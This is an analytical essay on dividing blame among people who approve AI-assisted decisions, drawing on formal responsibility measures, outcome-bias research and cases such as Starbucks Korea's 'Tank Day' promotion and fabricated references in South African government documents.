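Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility assumes that all the facts are known. They define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's average degree of responsibility across the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has live bullets but not which one. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each of the ten thought he had a one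 in ten chance of having the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the agency's rules say that any refusal stops a decision, but a reviewer thinks that managers overrule refusals 60% of the time. When a manager would overrule her, she isn't pivotal and scores 0. When no manager would, she scores 1. Her degree of blame for approving is therefore

0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4

This assumes that the manager's attitude is fixed. If the manager's decision to overrule could instead have gone differently, like a colleague's vote, one change would make the reviewer pivotal. She would then score 1/2 in those cases, and her degree of blame would rise to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.7. Chockler and Halpern's examples have the same problem. When Suzy and another child throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, her degree of responsibility is 1/2 in a simple model and can be 1 in a more detailed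 one. An investigator could therefore change a reviewer's score a great deal by describing the same events differently.

The reviewer's belief might also be unreasonable. If she had heard one story about an overruled refusal and never asked whether it was true, giving her a score of 0.4 rewards her for being cynical. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed, but high given what the doctor should have known. The agency would similarly have to decide what a reasonable reviewer would have believed. It should consider only what that reviewer could have known before approving the decision, since the error will look more obvious afterwards.

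Refusing can also be costly. Friedenberg and Halpern describe an earlier formula by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, which multiplies the difference a person thought they could make by

(N − c) / N

where c is the extra cost of acting differently and N determines how much that cost matters. Suppose N is 100 and the reviewer thinks that refusing has a 40% chance of saving the benefit. If refusing means paperwork with a cost of 5, her score is 0.4 × 0.95, or 0.38. If it puts her job at risk, with a cost of 80, her score is 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08. These costs are invented, and choosing N is itself a moral judgement about how much a reviewer should be willing to sacrifice for a claimant.

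### When reviewers could have acted together

Reviewers who expect their colleagues to approve may think refusing is pointless. Friedenberg and Halpern describe 100 fishermen who share a lake. The fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman expects at least ten others to overfish, so he does too, and the fish die out. Each was right that he couldn't have saved the fish alone, so a formula applied to one person at a time assigns each fisherman almost no blame.

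Friedenberg and Halpern think the fishermen's blame depends partly on how easily they could have coordinated. The group deserves little blame if they had no common language, but a lot if they could have agreed on a limit at a meeting. The Shapley value then divides the group's blame among them. The same could apply to three reviewers who vote by majority. They could have agreed to refuse suspicious files if they share an office and all know that the system merges records, but not if they never learn who else is reviewing a file.

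In another example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone wants to pass, but five members vote against it. A member who could easily have changed her vote gets a blame score of about 0.120, compared with 0.073 for one who would have found it harder. Even a member who voted for the bill gets about 0.022, because she could have put more pressure on the others. A reviewer who votes against approval, is outvoted and doesn't tell her colleagues why might deserve a little blame for the same reason, though far less than they do.

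### Relying on earlier approvals

A reviewer near the end of a chain may argue that two colleagues had already approved the file. The strength of this excuse depends on how carefully they checked it.

Suppose 5% of the system's recommendations are wrong. Two earlier reviewers pass every sound recommendation, and each independently catches 70% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 recommendations, 9,500 are sound and all of them reach the third reviewer. Of the 500 wrong ones, 150 get past the first reviewer and 45 get past both. The third reviewer therefore sees 9,545 files, of which 45, or 0.47%, are wrong. If both earlier reviewers had approved everything without looking, 5% of the third reviewer's files would be wrong. In a day of 180 files, the third reviewer would then see about nine errors instead of one.

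| What the earlier reviewers did | Chance that a file reaching the third reviewer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Both checked | 0.47% |
| One checked | 1.6% |
| Neither checked | 5% |

If the first two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the risk is higher than 0.47% even when both check. The third reviewer may see two approvals on her screen in all of these cases, so she needs another reason to believe that her colleagues checked, such as their results on planted errors or a specific fact that each recorded from the file.

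A later reviewer should also consider what she knows about earlier reviewers' working conditions. Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. The team leader in the benefit case presumably knew about the caseworker's quota. If rushing to meet it meant that the caseworker caught only 30% of errors, about 3.6% of the files he passed on would be wrong, not much better than the original 5%.

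A reviewer's reliance on colleagues also has to fit the reviewer's job. If the agency asks a lawyer to check only that a decision cites the right regulation, the lawyer can reasonably leave the birth dates to somebody else. But if the job is to recheck the whole file, having careful colleagues doesn't excuse skipping it, just as having an accurate system doesn't. If the agency considers a 0.47% risk acceptable, it can abolish the third approval.

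Reviewers should stop relying on earlier approvals at any sign that something is wrong. Once the quality officer noticed that the birth dates didn't match, the two earlier approvals were no longer a reason to approve, because both earlier reviewers might have missed the problem.

Reviewers at the start of a chain may rely on the people after them in the same way. A caseworker who is unsure about a file may pass it on because two more people will look at it. That is reasonable if she flags her doubt, but much less so if she approves the file without comment, because the next reviewer will take her approval to mean the file is fine. If every reviewer relies on the others, nobody checks and the risk stays at 5%.

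Someone who approves a file without reading it can let an error through and also make the next reviewer less careful. A later reviewer who reasonably trusted that approval deserves less blame. The person who gave it deserves blame for falsely implying to a colleague that the file had been read, whether or not the colleague believed it.

### Why equal scores don't mean equal blame

Any refusal would have stopped the decision in the benefit case, so each of the three reviewers has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The three behaved very differently, but both formulas score them equally because they measure only how each approval affected the outcome. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which moral judgements need to take into account.

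Degree of blame does take beliefs into account, but it can, strangely, give the same score to a reviewer who checked a file and one who relied on that check. Suppose again that 5% of recommendations are wrong and the caseworker catches 70% of errors. After checking a file and finding nothing, she should think there is a 1.6% chance that it is wrong. A team leader who trusts her check and doesn't open the file should think the same. Leaving aside the chance that a later reviewer would refuse, both have a degree of blame of about 0.016. The quality officer, who had seen the mismatch, would have a much higher score.

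*Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) proposes that someone is blamable for an outcome if it happened and they knew how to prevent it. This definition doesn't separate the reviewers either, because all three knew how to prevent every wrongful stop by refusing every file.

*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refinement that considers what is normal as well as what would have changed the outcome. This helps assign blame to the team leader if other team leaders open their files. If none of them do, failing to open a file is normal in that office, even though it is still wrong.

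Courts have long divided damages between people whose faults caused the same harm, which lawyers call comparative fault. In the United States, section 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* lists two factors for assigning each person's share. The first is the nature of the person's conduct, including whether they were aware of the risk or indifferent to it and whether they intended the harm. The second is how strongly their conduct was causally connected to the harm.

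Canadian courts give causation even less weight. According to UBC Wiki's *Apportionment of liability*, they assign shares by how blameworthy each party was and how far each departed from the standard of care, rather than by how much each contributed to the harm.

An agency deciding whom to blame can ask questions similar to those a court asks when dividing damages. It should also consider each person's role, since the role determines how much care others can expect of that person.

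| | Caseworker | Team leader | Quality officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowledge | Didn't notice the error | Knew they hadn't checked | Noticed the mismatch |
| Conduct | Tried to check in the time allowed | Approved without opening the file | Approved despite the fault |
| Role | First check, under a quota | Check the file again | Catch what others had missed |

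On these facts, the quality officer deserves the most blame and the caseworker the least, if she deserves any. The team leader comes in between, having been indifferent to a risk that the officer actually saw. If the officer had honestly taken the mismatch for a typing error, the team leader might deserve the most.

Exact percentages are harder to justify. Suppose a jury assigned 60% to the officer, 30% to the team leader and 10% to the caseworker, and then learned about the manager who set the target. If it gave the manager 40% and kept the others in the same proportions, their shares would fall to 36%, 18% and 6%. They would fall because the percentages divide a sum of money and so have to add up to 100. None of the three would have behaved any better, though the caseworker would now have a stronger excuse.

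Even the payment may not follow the percentages. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full damages from any one of the people liable, who must then try to recover some of it from the rest. Chockler and Halpern describe two children who break a $100 bottle together. If one has no money, the owner can collect the whole $100 from the other. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that the child who pays doesn't necessarily deserve all the blame, since the law has other aims when it decides who pays. One is presumably to make sure the victim gets the money.

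## Why one person is singled out, and what the records can prove

In the benefit case, the quality officer probably deserves the most blame and the caseworker the least, but the agency dismissed only the caseworker. Many employees seem to expect this kind of treatment. In IBM's September 2026 survey, 43% of employees said they take the blame when AI goes wrong. IBM sells AI systems, and the figure measures what employees believe, which may differ from how often employers blame them. *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era* (Engelland, 2026) cites a survey by Engelland's employer, Thomson Reuters, in which 47% of respondents placed final responsibility for an AI-assisted error on the individual professional.

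The reviewer is singled out partly because the approval log contains their name, while the person who set the quota may not appear in any log. People's habits of judgement can also make the reviewer look guiltier than the facts warrant.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked students to rate decisions other people had made under uncertainty. In one case, a doctor performed a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other.

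The students rated the doctor's decision higher when the patient lived, even though the doctor had the same information in both versions. Baron and Hershey found this outcome bias in five studies, some of which used gambles for money. Students who were asked whether outcomes should affect their ratings said no, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the medical experiment in 2023 with nearly 700 online participants and found the same bias.

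The caseworker reviewed 180 files that day, probably all in much the same way. If the system had not merged two claimants' records, the two minutes she spent on this file would have seemed normal. If two minutes is too short, the agency should worry about the other 179 files too.

A bad outcome can still be evidence of carelessness when an investigator knows little else. Suppose one reviewer in ten approves everything without looking, and the rest catch 70% of errors. If a wrong decision gets past a reviewer, the chance that this reviewer didn't look is

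0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 27%

That is well above the original 10%, but the reviewer probably did look. If other evidence establishes that she read the file, the outcome no longer helps to show whether she did. Baron and Hershey's students were in this position because they had all the information the doctor had.

Knowing the outcome also makes an error seem easier to spot. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who were told how an event ended thought that ending was more likely than people who weren't told did. An investigator who opens the claimant's file already knowing about the birth dates will see the mismatch at once and may wonder how anyone missed it. It would be fairer to have the investigator review ten files, including this one,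 before learning which went wrong.

Baron and Hershey's participants were students who read short descriptions and had no stake in the result. A manager who investigates a wrongful decision has more time and detail, which may reduce the bias. But the manager also faces a claimant, a newspaper or a minister demanding to know who was responsible.

### Blame within a group

In *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) studied how people judge team members when several contributed to a result. They varied the rules so that sometimes the team could succeed only if a particular player did, and sometimes other players could make up for that player's failure.

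They concluded that two things affect how responsible a player seems. One is how close the player came to being pivotal, which they measured as Chockler and Halpern did. The other is criticality, their term for how important the player seemed to the result before anybody had acted.

All three reviewers in the benefit case were equally pivotal. If people judge reviewers as they judge players, any difference in blame would come from how important each reviewer seemed beforehand. Someone who thinks the caseworker checks the files and the other two countersign them would blame her most, while someone who relies on the quality officer to catch mistakes would blame the officer. Both could do so without asking what either reviewer did with the file.

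That may explain some of the blame that falls on the first or last person in a chain, but the players in the experiment simply succeeded or failed. Reviewers can also fail by not trying, or notice a fault and approve anyway, and people surely care about that when they know it. The risk of blaming someone for their place in the chain is greatest early on, when a manager knows only the job titles and the result.

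### When the machine is wrong too

A reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation has made a mistake after the AI system made one. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about similar pairs of mistakes. Participants read stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers, one in control and one who could step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

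When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues worry that the public will underreact to faults in automated cars, and that juries will therefore do too little to make the cars safer.

If the same is true of benefit decisions, people will tend to overlook the merged records and concentrate on the caseworker who missed them. But she had two minutes with a file, and a driver may have a second or two before a crash. The participants also had nothing to lose, whereas an employer that chose the AI system has a reason to blame the reviewer even if it has no bias at all. (Elish's moral crumple zone describes the result.)

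*Randomized study of the impact of AI on perceived legal liability for radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) examined a situation closer to a reviewer's. More than 1,300 people acted as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or cancer. Some read that the radiologist had worked without AI, some that an AI system had also missed the problem, and some that the AI had found it but the radiologist had disagreed.

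| What the jurors read | Sided with the patient over a missed brain bleed | Sided with the patient over a missed cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The radiologist looked considerably worse to the jurors after overruling an AI system that turned out to be right. Agreeing with a system that turned out to be wrong gave hardly any protection, since the differences between the first two rows are small and could easily be chance. The three reviewers in the benefit case also agreed with a system that was wrong, so pointing to its output might not help them much with people like these jurors.

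When jurors in the brain bleed case learned how often the AI raised false alarms, the share who sided with the patient against the radiologist fell from 72.9% to 48.8%. The fall in the cancer case was small enough that it could be due to chance. A reviewer who sees 50 false alarms a day has a good reason to dismiss the next warning, but a log entry that reads "warning ignored" doesn't show that reason. An agency that investigates a reviewer for ignoring a warning should find out how many of the system's warnings are false.

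These jurors judged one doctor who was being sued. They didn't have to choose among several people who had approved the same decision, or decide whether anyone should lose a job. The study is good evidence that an AI system's output changes how people see a human mistake, but weak evidence of how an employer will divide blame among reviewers.

### Starbucks Korea's "Tank Day"

On 18 May 1980, people in the South Korean city of Gwangju rose up for democracy, and the army sent in tanks and paratroopers and killed hundreds of civilians. On 18 May 2026, Starbucks Korea held a "Tank Day" to sell a tumbler called the Tank. The advertising told customers to put it on the desk with a "tak", the sound of a slap. In 1987, the police claimed that a student activist, Park Jong-chul, had collapsed when an officer slapped a desk, but they had tortured him to death.

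Starbucks Korea stopped the promotion the same day. Its parent, the retail conglomerate Shinsegae Group, began an investigation on 19 May and announced the results on 26 May. *Tumbler slogan written by asking AI*, in the newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that the investigators examined 15 people: five working-level staff, five executives and five people in the approval line. They searched work email, laptops and the internal messenger, and held interviews. They found no clear evidence that anyone had meant to mock the uprising.

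| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 April | The e-commerce team fixes the name "Tank Day" and the date |
| 22 April | Senior managers and the chief executive approve the proposal |
| 8 May | The team adds the "tak" slogan |
| 15 May | The promotion begins with a different tumbler |
| 18 May | Tank Day, public outcry and the end of the promotion |
| 19–26 May | Shinsegae investigates |
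| 5 August | Police search the headquarters |

The proposal went to the team leader, then the planning manager, the head of the division and finally the chief executive. Seven people had to agree to the campaign, and some approved it without opening the email attachment that contained the design. To save time, the company also skipped the usual checks by its legal and social responsibility teams. No one objected at any stage to holding a Tank Day on 18 May.

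Staff told the investigators that they had been looking for a line to rhyme with the slogan for another tumbler and had asked a generative AI system, but it isn't clear what they asked it. Lee and Kim report in *Shinsegae's internal audit "had limits"* that staff wanted help with the rhyme, but also that the employee behind the slogan had asked the AI whether it was appropriate. Asking whether the slogan might offend anyone, and being told it wouldn't, would count as a check, though a poor one, whereas just asking for ideas and picking one would not. The prompt and the reply would show which happened.

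An AI system might well have written such a slogan without comment. The newspaper Segye Ilbo reports in *Starbucks "asked AI"* that it asked Gemini and ChatGPT for marketing material for a Tank tumbler going on sale on 18 May, and that neither included a warning with the material it produced. Engelland argues that a model would have spotted the problem immediately if asked to check the finished campaign, though he doesn't describe a test. Both accounts could be right, because writing a slogan is a different task from checking it for offensive meanings, which would have taken the team perhaps a minute to request.

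### Relieved of duty or dismissed

According to Financial News (26 May 2026), Shinsegae removed the five staff involved in the campaign from their duties and put them on standby. It dismissed the chief executive and the executive in charge, and said the division head's treatment would depend on the investigation's results. English-language commentary has been less clear about what happened to the staff. Engelland writes that somebody who moved too fast on a Friday "became somebody without a job". But Shinsegae also said it would dismiss anyone the police found to have acted deliberately, which would make little sense if the five had already lost their jobs.

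Removing people from their duties while an employer works out what happened can be a reasonable precaution, because it protects evidence and avoids a final decision that might be wrong. *Limits to the inquiry into the Starbucks allegations* (Segye Ilbo) points out that Shinsegae removed all five from their duties without establishing who had done what. That is defensible as a precaution but would be hard to justify as a punishment, because one person proposed the name, somebody suggested the slogan, and others on the team may have done neither.

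The chief executive was dismissed before the investigation began. Lee (2026) reported in the Seoul Shinmun on 18 May that Shinsegae's chairman had told the chief executive of the dismissal and ordered that everyone involved be found and held to account. Nobody had yet established who had seen the slogan or whether the approvers had read the design.

One argument for dismissing the chief executive doesn't depend on those facts. A chief executive is accountable for how the company reviews what it publishes, and this one had personally approved the campaign. But that argument is about the role, so someone who dismisses a chief executive because the company needs a new leader should say so, rather than imply that an investigation has found the culprit.

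At the press conference on 26 May, the chairman said the responsibility was his. Inside Retail reports that the mayor of Gwangju accused him of hiding behind his employees. His accusation resembles Thompson's complaint about leaders who publicly take responsibility and then suffer few consequences, although the boycott did cost the group a great deal of money. Starbucks Korea also closed its shops early so all its staff could attend history training. Engelland estimates that this involved about 24,000 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the campaign.

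### What each approver had in front of them

News coverage emphasized the unopened attachment, which is damning. But before blaming an approver for the slogan, we need to know whether it was visible in the attachment.

Jeong, in *The Starbucks inquiry that "had limits"*, reports that the planning manager, the division head and the chief executive approved the proposal on 22 April. The team added the slogan on 8 May and didn't report it to executives or senior management. If that is right, the April approval didn't cover the slogan, however carefully the executives read the proposal, and senior management never reviewed any contribution the AI system made on 8 May.

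The approvers could have noticed the name and the date, which the team had fixed a week before they approved the proposal. Both were probably in the proposal itself, so an approver may not have needed the attachment to see that the company was planning a Tank Day for 18 May. An approver who read the name and date and saw no problem made a different mistake from one who read nothing.

It is less clear what the attachment contained. Kyunghyang Shinmun and Inside Retail both say it held the design, but neither dates the email. If the email was sent before 8 May, the attachment would not have shown the slogan. If it was sent later, all seven approvers may have been able to see the slogan by opening the attachment, and it would be misleading to say that nobody had reported it to the managers among them. The email's date could therefore change how much blame several people deserve.

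| Part of the campaign | Who could have caught it | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The name "Tank Day" on 18 May | The team and everyone who approved the proposal | Whether each approver read the proposal |
| The "tak" slogan | The team | Whether the design email contained it |
| The combination of all three | Anyone who saw the finished advertising | Whether anyone above the team saw it before launch |

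The approvers' silence is also ambiguous. If all seven had read the proposal carefully and none had thought of Gwangju, that would be some evidence that the connection was easier to miss than it looked afterwards, or that they all had the same blind spot. Since some of them didn't open the attachment, their silence is weaker evidence for either explanation and mostly shows that nobody was checking.

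Outcome bias makes the case harder to judge. Lee and Kim report that the campaign had three parts, each named after a tumbler: Dante Day on 15 May, Tank Day on 18 May and Nasu Day on 20 May. The same team planned all three. The company chose the 18th for the Tank because it expected strong online sales on a Monday. If the Tank and the Nasu had swapped dates, an approver who never opened the attachment would have been just as careless. The slogan might still have upset people who remembered Park, but Tank Day would not have fallen on the anniversary of the massacre, and there would probably have been far less outrage.

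So the approvers who didn't look deserve as much criticism for Dante Day, which offended nobody, as for Tank Day. Tank Day was still serious. Skipping a check is wrong because one day the check will matter, and an approver at a company with about three trillion won in annual sales could foresee that. But the size of the boycott, which according to Inside Retail cut weekly payments by about a quarter, is a poor measure of how badly any approver behaved.

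### Deleted messages and withheld phones

Starbucks Korea kept internal chat messages for only seven days. Anything the team wrote about the slogan on 8 May would have been deleted by about 15 May, three days before the public outcry. The April messages in which the team chose the name had already been deleted. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs doesn't apply to a Korean tumbler promotion, but keeping the messages that long would have preserved both sets until well after the outcry.

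The company's policy of deleting messages after a week is enough to explain why those messages are missing, so the gap is not evidence against the staff. If anything, the company should accept some of the uncertainty its policy creates. Under Blackstone consistency, the missing messages shouldn't add to anyone's blame.

Jeong reports that three of the five staff, including the person who first proposed the name "Tank Day", refused to hand over their phones, citing privacy. According to Lee and Kim, the other two agreed because they wanted to prove their innocence. The refusals do not prove that the other three had something to hide, though it is easy to read them that way.

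They may have. But a phone also contains medical messages, family arguments, photographs and rude remarks about the boss, and an innocent person could reasonably refuse to show them to an employer. Suppose half of innocent employees would refuse and 90% of guilty ones would. If an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that an employee is guilty, a refusal raises it to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 17%

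The figures are invented, but a refusal would be strong evidence only if innocent people hardly ever refused. An investigator could get more relevant evidence with less intrusion by asking an independent specialist to search the phones for messages about the campaign and ignore the rest.

Without the messages, Shinsegae had to rely heavily on what staff said. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to describe an accident. The story about the rhyme and the AI is convenient, but it is also quite believable, since the Nasu slogan existed and the two lines sound alike. Shinsegae left the question of intent to the police.

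### The police investigation

The police had trouble getting the evidence too. They first asked for a search warrant on 8 June, according to Segye Ilbo's (2026) report on the August search. Prosecutors sent the request back because they thought insult was the only alleged offence that might stand up, and because Shinsegae was cooperating. On 17 June, police questioned the head of Shinsegae's audit team, as The Korea Times reported in *Shinsegae official questioned over Starbucks Korea's 'Tank Day' promotion* (2026).

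On 5 August, about 40 investigators spent roughly nine hours searching the company's headquarters on suspicion of insult. The reported targets included the phones of the former chief executive and of the people who planned the promotion, according to AsiaToday. *Who planned "Tank Day"?* (Koo, 2026) reports that the police want to establish whether anyone acted deliberately and how far each person was involved. The internal investigation had not managed to establish how far each person was involved.

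The police investigation was apparently still open on 26 November, when the new chief executive promised to cooperate with it. Segye Ilbo's *Half a year after "Tank Day"* reports that he also said the failure to review the advertising properly couldn't be blamed on one department or one person. By then, Starbucks Korea had set up a team to review its content and tightened approvals in its e-commerce division. AsiaToday adds that the company now has a checklist of sensitive subjects, such as history, disasters and the military, and that several departments review a campaign before launch.

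A criminal case can't settle all of the employment questions, because an approver can deserve dismissal without having committed a crime. If police find that nobody intended to insult the victims, an approver who didn't open the attachment will still have failed to do the job. If they find that one employee did intend it, the approvers will have been deceived to some extent, but they will also have failed when a check was most needed.

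### South Africa's fabricated references

In South Africa, two government departments suspended officials over fabricated references in documents that the Cabinet had also approved. AI systems are known for inventing plausible references. As at Starbucks Korea, the employer acted against people lower down even though those at the top had approved the result.

Singling out the officials who compiled or checked the reference list isn't necessarily unfair. Finding errors in it was part of their job, whereas ministers in a cabinet decide whether they agree with a policy and can reasonably expect somebody else to have checked the references. The Cabinet's approval therefore doesn't excuse the officials.

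Fabricated references are also much easier to catch than merged records or an unfortunate date, because anyone can search for a title and see whether it exists. Suppose a document has 60 references and six are invented. An official who looks up ten at random has a 68% chance of finding at least one fake, and the searches might take 20 minutes. An official who approved the document would find it hard to plead lack of time or expertise, unless somebody had added the references after the check.

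But "the officials responsible for the document" could include the person who used the AI system, a colleague who edited the text, a manager who signed it and an adviser who sent it to the Cabinet. The person who pasted in the references knew where they came from. The manager might have seen a polished list with no sign that AI had produced it. If a colleague had told the manager that nobody had checked the references, the manager would be much more to blame.

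Only a disciplinary decision, with reasons, could establish what each official did wrong. A suspension doesn't, because the official may not yet have had a chance to explain. In *Long v South African Breweries* (2019), South Africa's Constitutional Court held that an employer need not hear an employee's side before a precautionary suspension. That is sensible when the suspension is on full pay and for a good reason.

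### What a fair investigation must establish

A list of approvals gives an investigator the names and times. To judge each approver, the investigator also needs to know what that person saw, how long they had to decide, whether they could refuse, and what anyone had told them.

| What to establish | Where to look | Open question in the benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| The version the approver saw | Saved screens, dated drafts, email attachments | Were both birth dates on the caseworker's screen? |
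| The time available | Quotas, deadlines, the day's workload | How much time did the team leader have? |
| The power to refuse | Rules, and what happened after earlier refusals | Did managers punish people for refusing? |
| Warnings | Alerts, emails, complaints, earlier errors | Did anyone know that the system merged records? |

The version each reviewer approved matters because documents and screens change. Starbucks Korea's team added a slogan after the executives had approved the campaign, and an AI system may summarise the same file differently a week later. The simplest safeguard is to save a copy of exactly what each reviewer could see when they approved it. If someone changes the content afterwards, the earlier approvals should lapse, and the log should record who made the change. An organisation that lets people add content after approval can't fairly blame the earlier approvers for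 those additions.

A log may record how long each reviewer spent on a decision without showing how much time they had. The investigator therefore also needs the quotas and workloads, and should ask who caused the time pressure. At Starbucks Korea, somebody decided that speed mattered more than the legal check, and that person may deserve more blame than an approver who expected the lawyers to look at the campaign.

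An investigator can check whether reviewers could really refuse by counting earlier refusals and seeing what happened after each one. If there were none, the investigator can privately ask several reviewers what they think would have happened if they had refused, before they learn what the others said.

A warning can count against the people who received it. If a colleague had told the three reviewers that the system was merging records, each of them would have had a reason to compare birth dates. If the caseworker had warned her manager about her quota, that would count against the manager instead. A warning the system showed on every file counts for less than one it showed only on this file, because people stop reading messages that never change.

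The investigator should put these questions to everyone in the chain, and to the managers who designed it, before deciding who is likely to be at fault. Otherwise the investigator will gather the most evidence about whoever was suspected first. An agency that examined only the caseworker's work would learn that she spent two minutes on her review, but not that the team leader hadn't opened the file or that the quality officer had noticed a mismatch. The agency should also stop routine deletion of messages on the day a complaint arrives, tell each person what it has found, and let them answer.

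Some facts will remain unknown. An employer usually doesn't need as much certainty as a criminal court, but it does need evidence about the person it punishes. If it can prove only that one of five people wrote something, it can't honestly tell any of them that the evidence shows they did it, but it can change how the team works, move people to other tasks, or ask someone senior to answer for the process.

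## What makes a penalty proportionate

Once an employer knows what an employee did wrong, it must choose between retraining, a warning, a demotion, dismissal and doing nothing. A penalty is proportionate if it fits the fault, the harm and the person's circumstances, such as their experience, record and working conditions.

The same carelessness may hurt someone badly or hurt nobody. To avoid outcome bias, an employer should therefore base the penalty on the harm a reviewer could have foreseen rather than the harm that occurred. Skipping a check before stopping someone's income is worse than skipping one before changing an address, regardless of what happens afterward.

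A penalty should also depend more on a reviewer's habits than on a single incident. In the earlier example, where 1.6% of the files that had passed the caseworker's check were wrong, a team leader who checked 1,000 of them would catch about 11 errors. A team leader who never opens a file lets those 11 errors through, whether or not anyone complains. The actual harm should still determine how much compensation the agency owes.

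### Reason's culpability tree

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, set out a decision tree for judging how blameworthy an unsafe act is. James Reason was a psychologist who studied accidents in industries such as aviation and rail. An investigator applies the tree separately to each person's act:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the police.
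2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? If so, they are highly culpable, but less so if they were treating a medical condition.
3. Did the person knowingly break safe operating procedures? If the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, this may be a reckless violation. If not, it is a system-induced violation.
4. Would a comparable colleague have made the same error? If not, the investigator looks for problems with training, selection or experience. If there are any, it is a system-induced error, and otherwise it may be a negligent one.
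5. If a colleague would have made the same error, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests that the person needs training or a different job.

Reason gives the example of the technician whose faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A well-trained colleague would not have worked as he did. But he was largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so his error was system-induced.

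Reason considers sabotage and dangerous drug use always unacceptable, and thinks system-induced and blameless errors don't deserve punishment. Cases in between, from drug use with a medical excuse to possible negligence, need careful judgement. He suggests from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

David Marx, an aircraft engineer who later took a law degree, popularised a simpler scheme with three categories. Human error is an unintended slip or mistake, and the employer should console the person. At-risk behaviour is a choice whose danger the person doesn't recognise or wrongly thinks is justified, and the employer should coach them. Reckless behaviour is consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and it deserves punishment. The category doesn't depend on the harm that results.

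Both schemes are ways of achieving a just culture, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires by law in civil aviation. The regulation defines a just culture as one that doesn't punish people for conduct in keeping with their experience and training, but doesn't tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. An employer may not penalise staff because of what a safety report reveals, even if somebody else filed it. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct, or a serious disregard of an obvious risk combined with a "profound failure of professional responsibility". A benefits agency isn't bound by this regulation but could adopt the same rule.

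### What the other approvals prove

The fourth step of Reason's tree is the substitution test, which he took from Neil Johnston. Johnston asks whether a comparable person would be likely to have behaved differently. Reason also asks whether some well-motivated and equally competent person could have made the same error, and suggests putting this second question to a "jury" of peers.

Suppose competent caseworkers catch 70% of errors like this one. The caseworker who missed it fails Johnston's version of the test, because a substitute would probably have caught it. But she passes Reason's version, because three in ten competent caseworkers would also have missed it. Reason's version is fairer for a single miss, because under Johnston's every competent caseworker would fail on three in ten of these errors.

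When several people approve the same faulty decision, each approval may make the others' mistake look normal. An approval is evidence that the error was hard to spot only if the person who gave it read the file carefully and still missed the error.

The team leader's approval therefore doesn't help the caseworker, and the quality officer's approval counts against her, although the officer may have had more than two minutes for the review.

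*Just culture* (Dekker, 2008) describes an anaesthetist who took the wrong vial from a drawer where two drugs had matching yellow labels and caps. When he told his colleagues, he learned that they had made the same mistake. They had all been trying to do the job properly, so the repeated mistake was good evidence that the drawer was the problem.

### The three reviewers in the tree

No reviewer in the benefit case seems to have meant to harm the claimant, and nothing suggests that drugs or alcohol were involved. The results therefore depend on the later steps.

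| Reviewer | What decides the result | Result | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | A competent colleague could easily have missed the error in two minutes | Blameless error | If the two birth dates were side by side on the first screen, it may be negligent |
| Team leader | Knowingly skipped a check there was time to do | Possible reckless violation | If there wasn't enough time, it is a system-induced violation |
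| Quality officer | Knowingly approved a faulty file | Possible reckless violation | If the officer honestly thought it was a typing error, the substitution test applies |

If the agency's rules required a full check of every file, the caseworker may have knowingly broken them by reading quickly. But nobody could fully check a file in two minutes, so this would be a system-induced violation and the agency would still be at fault.

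The team leader might reply that no team leader opens files. The substitution test doesn't help here, because it compares the team leader's conduct with what a well-motivated colleague would do. But a Vietnam Airlines guide that restates Reason's tree also includes the question of whether breaking the rule had become part of local working practices. If managers knew that team leaders weren't opening files and did nothing, they share the blame, and it would be unfair to single out one team leader for punishment without first warning them all.

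The team leader and the quality officer get the same result, though the officer knew that something was wrong with this particular file. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, where people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from strong automation bias, where they follow it despite knowing of such evidence. The paper associates the weak form with negligence. The team leader's conduct resembles the weak form and the officer's the strong form, so the officer should normally face the heavier penalty.

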